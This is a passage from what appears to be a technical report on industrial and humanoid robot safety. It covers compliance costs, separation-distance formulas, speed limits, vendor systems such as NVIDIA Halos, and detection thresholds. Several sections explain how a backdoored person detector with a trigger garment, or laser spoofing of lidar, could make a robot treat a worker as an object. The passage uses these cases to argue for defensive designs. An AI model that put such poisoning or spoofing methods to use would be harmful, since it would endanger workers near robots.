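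The standard was still in its final vote in early October 2026. Makers cannot wait for it, because even without an approved standard they must assess the risks using current technical standards (Taylor Wessing, 2026). According to Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards*, the Commission also planned to publish a guide to the Regulation by January 2027, with one working group on corruption. Publication in January 2027 would leave makers little time to apply the guide.

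### Costs, small makers and shared data

According to the industry request, compliance would cost more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the basic design behind a range of machines. The listed items add up to €1.33 million, including €1.2 million for six full-time staff over two years. That would be €2,660 per robot if spread over 500 robots, or €133 if spread over 10,000. The burden would therefore be greatest for small makers, although these are the industry's own estimates and include work for the Cyber Resilience Act.

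The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposes any delay to the requirements. It argues that manufacturers have known about them for years, and that those who have not prepared would not do so with more time. Buyers would also find it hard to tell protected machines from unprotected ones sold during the delay.

Most of the industry's estimate is for staff time. Calculating a hash costs almost nothing, and free signing tools exist. Small makers may find it harder to keep the private key safe for the life of a robot. If an attacker steals the key, every robot that trusts it will accept the attacker's updates.

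In open robotics communities, a signature on a shared recording identifies the account that uploaded it but doesn't show whether the uploader is honest. Strict identity checks would discourage some of the hobbyists who contribute to collections such as LeRobot's. But even a small team can record the exact version of a dataset it used, because sharing sites based on the version-control program Git already calculate hashes for their files.

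The Machinery Regulation covers products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so it appears to place no duty on a hobbyist who only uploads recordings. A company that uses those recordings to build a robot has duties, even if it uses the robot only in its own warehouse. The company could use shared recordings to train the robot to grasp objects, but train the person detector on a smaller collection that it has labelled and signed itself.

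Verified start-up can also stop owners from changing their robots' software. If a robot runs only software signed by its maker, nobody else can repair a flaw after the maker goes out of business, and independent researchers may find it harder to look for flaws. A maker could let owners install their own keys using a physical switch inside the robot, but anyone else who opened the robot could then install keys too.

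## Safety functions that work when the category is wrong

Signatures and tests can't guarantee that a robot's categories are right. Long before robots could recognise people, industrial engineers avoided this problem by designing machines to slow or stop for anything in their way.

### Sensors that react to anything

A light curtain is a set of light beams across an opening, and the machine stops when something interrupts them. A safety laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is nearest. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) also lists pressure-sensitive floors and a robot skin that detects obstacles 2 to 5 cm away.

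*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot arm with a scanner that monitors two zones. The arm stops if anything comes closer than d₀ and works at its normal speed v_nom if nothing is within d₁. In between, its speed depends on the distance d:

v = v_nom · (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

If d₀ is 1 metre and d₁ is 3 metres, the arm slows to half speed for a worker or a pallet 2 metres away. Laser scanners can't distinguish people from other moving objects, as Bricher and Müller (2025) point out in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. A poisoned detector or a swapped class list therefore has no effect on this stop. The stop would also work on a machine with no category for people, and the arm in Goseong may have been such a machine.

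Engineers can calculate how reliable such a stop is. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop that cuts the power through two monitored switches. Its calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one every 136 million hours. This figure covers hardware faults but not the risk that an intruder shrinks the scanner's protective zone in its settings.

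### How much distance a robot needs

The protective zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop before it reaches someone. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the minimum distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

If the person moves at speed v_h and the robot at v_r, and the robot takes T_r to react and T_s to stop, then the person covers S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s) while the robot reacts and stops, and the robot covers S_r = v_r·T_r while it reacts. The table shows the formula's results for two robot arms.

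| Term | Meaning | Fast arm | Slow arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers until the robot has stopped | 160 cm | 18.4 cm |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it brakes | 125 cm | 2.4 cm |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 7 cm | 2.3 cm |
| C | How far a body part can reach in before the sensor detects it | Left out | 8 cm |
| Z_d | Possible error in the person's position | Left out | 2 cm |
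| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's position | Left out | 2 cm |
| S_p | Minimum distance | 292 cm | 35 cm |

Himmelsbach and colleagues give the example of the fast arm, which moves at 2.5 m/s towards a person walking at 1.6 m/s. Their results imply a reaction time of half a second and a stopping time of another half second. This stopping time is a cautious estimate, because an arm that brakes evenly from 2.5 m/s within 7 cm needs only about 0.06 seconds.

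The values for the slow arm come from *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026), except for the braking distance, which assumes that the arm slows at a constant rate. This arm moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in 0.15 seconds. The person's assumed speed is only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. At a normal walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the minimum distance would be 53 cm.

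### Limits on speed and force

A robot can also work so gently that a collision is tolerable. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that the limit on its speed depends on the largest force F_max that a part of the body may receive, the stiffness k of that part, and the effective masses of the robot and the body part, m_r and m_h. Setting the energy of the collision equal to the energy that the body part can absorb gives

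½μv² = F_max² / (2k), so v_max = F_max / √(μk)

where μ = m_r·m_h / (m_r + m_h). Take, for illustration, a force limit of 200 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a body mass of 40 kg. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg may then move at 0.45 m/s, and one of 100 kg at 0.24 m/s.

If the robot never exceeds this speed, the person is protected even if every sensor misses them. This protects them little if the robot is holding a knife, because the blade concentrates the force on a very small area.

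### Why makers want robots to recognise people

Stopping for everything slows production. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), stop zones that scaled with the robot's speed made production take 11% longer than it would have without stops. Bricher and Müller used deep learning to locate people and parts of their bodies, which cut the time per work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They stress that their system is a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

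Himmelsbach and colleagues wanted an arm to keep working when a driverless vehicle passed. They multiplied S_h by a variable T, which is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. For the fast arm, this reduces the minimum distance from 2.92 to 1.32 metres. (They also give figures of 3.5 and 1.5 metres, which don't fit their own formula.)

A wrong label shortens the distance in the same way. If a person and the arm move straight towards each other from 1.32 metres apart, they meet after about 0.3 seconds. The arm takes 0.5 seconds to react, so it hits the person at full speed.

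Himmelsbach and colleagues set T with a thermal camera, counting anything warmer than 24 °C as a person. They note that mistaking a warm machine for a person only wastes time, but they don't discuss mistaking a person for a machine. Beyond 2 metres, one of their two cameras could not distinguish a person from an empty room, and clothing that hides body heat could also cause the system to miss a person.

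They also suggest setting T to the probability that something is a person. If the detector is 90% sure that a person is a machine, T is 0.1 and the minimum distance is 1.48 metres, which is still much too short for a person.

Humanoid robots need recognition for another reason: their job is to handle things. Wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact. "If your safety principle is never touch anything, it makes it very hard," said Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, according to Tech Briefs (2025). Quartz reports that Amit Goel of the chip company NVIDIA said stopping for every obstacle is not enough for a humanoid.

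A humanoid may also fall over if it stops, a problem Ding and colleagues call the "fail-passive gap". An ordinary industrial arm is safe once its power is off, but a walking robot needs power and working software to stay upright. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step first.

Researchers put a light curtain across the open side of a work area for a Unitree G1 humanoid and estimated that the robot would take up to 1.1 seconds to stop, including up to 1 second for the stopping movement. A person moving at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 metres in that time. The standard formula adds 13 cm for a curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, so the curtain would have to be about 1.9 metres from the danger, but the whole work area measured only 3 by 1.5 metres.

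The 1.1 seconds includes the measured wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. The system allows up to 192 milliseconds before the robot halts by itself, and a delay that long would raise the distance to almost 2.2 metres. In 12 trials where the connection was cut, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds and never fell. But there is no certified way to guarantee a balanced stop, because it depends on the maker's balancing software.

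### NVIDIA's Halos and Agility's Digit

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June. It combines a computer, an operating system, safety software and a laboratory that inspects robots before outside bodies certify them. The company calls it the industry's first full-stack safety system for robots. The software was in early access at the time.

One part of Halos uses cameras mounted around a building. In an example from NVIDIA, a driverless forklift loads a trailer, where its sensors may mistake the cargo and walls for obstacles and make it move very slowly. When the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, Halos switches off the forklift's onboard safety system until someone enters. The program that decides this runs on a separate part of the chip with its own power supply and clock. According to NVIDIA, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept.

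A backdoor that makes the camera model miss a worker would be dangerous here, because the forklift would lose its own protection while the worker was present. The separate program would work correctly, but on a false report. Halos also checks for images unlike those in the training data, which should catch a blocked camera or failing light. This check might not catch a trigger such as a particular garment, since the poisoned training data would contain that garment. Combining several cameras may not help either if the same model processes all their images.

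Agility Robotics is building parts of Halos into Digit, its humanoid robot. The company says in *Built for the Real World* that an earlier Digit could fall if it lost contact with its external safety controller. Digit now carries a safety controller on board and comes to a controlled stop before its power goes off. Every Digit in use still works behind barriers. The next version is supposed to use NVIDIA's computer to detect people and share a space with them without barriers.

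Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the robot must first recognise that she is "a human, not a stone pillar", and that the company has solved this problem. The claim comes from the manufacturer, and the product is not yet on general sale. The company's technology chief planned a release by the end of 2026, according to van der Hoeven in *Humanoids Beyond the Hype*, while OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* gives early 2027 for full commercial availability. As of June 2026, an outside body had yet to grant final certification.

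Neither company's description mentions poisoned training data. NVIDIA's covers encryption, authentication of devices and cybersecurity inspections. Agility promises to monitor its models for failures and for "drift", a gradual loss of accuracy. This monitoring could reveal a detector that is getting worse at recognising everyone, but not a backdoor that hasn't been triggered.

### What the standards say about tampered data

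ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), adds cybersecurity "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". The second part now includes most of ISO/TS 15066.

*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition of the standard with the 2011 edition, which did not mention cybersecurity. Makers must now assess cyber threats and, if a threat could make the robot unsafe, add protections such as user authentication and encryption. The standard also provides for checksums on safety settings, which should reveal a change to the size of a protective zone, and for protection against corrupted or delayed messages. None of the provisions the paper describes deals with training data. That matters little for a laser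 scanner, but much more for a safety function that relies on a learned detector.

The new edition also creates a class of small robots with a moving mass of up to 10 kg, a force up to 50 newtons and a speed up to 250 mm/s. It allows their safety functions to be less reliable than those of larger robots, because small robots can do less harm.

Robots that have to balance need a separate standard. BSI, the British standards body, explains that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't cover the hazards of balancing robots. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is listed as a committee draft under consultation. Its published scope covers intended use and foreseeable misuse in workplaces closed to the public, and does not mention cybersecurity or tampered data.

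ISO's *Humanoid robot datasets*, another committee draft, comes closest to a rule on poisoned data. It sets security requirements for a dataset from planning to disposal. Until these drafts become standards, makers selling in Europe have the general duty under the Machinery Regulation to protect safety-critical data.

### How sure a robot should be

If a robot does use recognition, its maker has to decide how likely something must be to be a person before the robot treats it as one. Let p be that probability, c_h the cost of hitting a person and c_s the cost of a needless stop. Treating the thing as an object has an expected cost of p·c_h, if every person mistaken for an object is hit. Treating it as a person has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_s. The robot should therefore treat it as a person when

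p > c_s / (c_s + c_h)

Suppose a needless stop costs €1 in lost work and the maker values the harm of hitting someone at €1 million. If the robot would hit everyone it mistook for an object, it should stop when the chance that it is facing a person is above about one in a million. In practice, many people would step aside in time. If the robot would hit only one in 100 of the people it mistook for objects, the expected harm per mistake falls to €10,000 and the threshold rises to about one in 10,000.

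Many detectors accept a label only at a score of 0.50 or more. If the score were a probability, this threshold would be right only if a needless stop were as bad as hitting someone. The threshold of 0.90 in the earlier example of an edited settings file would be right only if a needless stop were nine times as bad. Scores are often not true probabilities, so the maker would first have to check how often things with a given score are people. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of the things the detector clears are people, the maker would have to examine about 30,000 of them and find no people among them.

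A tampered model can pass this check and still defeat the rule. Its scores are accurate for everyone in the test, but when a worker wears the trigger garment, it outputs a 0.0001% probability that the worker is a person. That is below the 0.01% threshold, so the robot treats the worker as an object. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can train the model to output an even lower probability.

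The maker can instead allow for the possibility that the report is false. Let b be the share of things in the robot's path that are people, and τ the probability that the detector confidently calls a person an object. If it always recognises real objects, the probability that something it calls an object is really a person is

p = bτ / (bτ + 1 − b)

With b at 10% and τ at 0.5%, p is about 0.06%, nearly six times the threshold, so the robot should treat the thing as a person however confident the detector is. With a second detector that fails independently, τ² replaces τ and p falls to about 0.0003%, which is below the threshold. If the same poisoned data corrupted both detectors, the second one would not help. Nobody can measure τ without knowing the trigger, so the maker has to assume a value.

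### Comparing the designs

The table shows what four designs would do if a detector confidently labelled a person "box".

| Design | What happens to the person | What can still defeat it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat unknown things as people | No protection, because "box" is a known category | Any confident wrong label | Extra stops |
| Two detectors, either of which can stop the robot | The robot stops if the second detector is sound | Shared training data or base model | False alarms from both |
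| Simple controller with its own distance sensor | The robot stops | A deceived sensor or altered settings | Stops for objects too |
| Limits on speed and force | A collision is gentle | Sharp tools, a falling robot or altered limits | Slow work |

A robot can treat unknown objects as people, which is the opposite of what Uber's software did in Tempe. This helps with ordinary uncertainty, but not against a backdoor that makes the robot confidently label a person as an object. It also lets a prankster stop the robot with any strange object.

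Two detectors protect people better than one if they are truly different. If each independently misses 5% of people and raises a false alarm in 1% of clear scenes, together they miss 0.25% and raise false alarms in about 2%. Training them on different pictures is not enough if both started from the same downloaded model or the same company labelled both sets. The laser attacks of Cao and colleagues showed that the robot must also stop when either detector finds a person, not only when they agree.

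A simple controller can check every movement that a learned model proposes. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes one that predicts how close the person and robot will get before the robot could stop, then limits the robot's commands to maintain the required separation. An engineer can check these calculations line by line, which is impossible for a VLA's weights. But if the controller gets the person's position from a learned person detector, a wrong label can leave it with no person to avoid, so it needs a distance sensor that reports every object. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Not an Accident* that such safety filters can themselves be exploited, with attacks on all seven types they tested.

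Some failures would affect several of these designs at once. A laser that removes a person from the lidar data can hide that person from both a lidar detector and a controller that uses the same lidar. An intruder with full control of the robot's computer could change the thresholds, zones and speed limits together, unless the safety controller runs on separate hardware with its own protected settings. On a humanoid, every stop also depends on the balancing software.

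A robot maker can reduce the danger from a wrong label by letting recognition add protection but never remove it. For instance, a robot could keep further away from a person than from a pallet but still stop for both. Under this rule, the forklift in NVIDIA's example could not switch off its onboard safety system, so it would lose much of the time that recognition was meant to save. As a compromise, the forklift could ignore the trailer walls only while moving slowly enough to stop on contact without injuring anyone. For a heavy vehicle, that speed could be very low, because a person caught between it and the wall can't move away.
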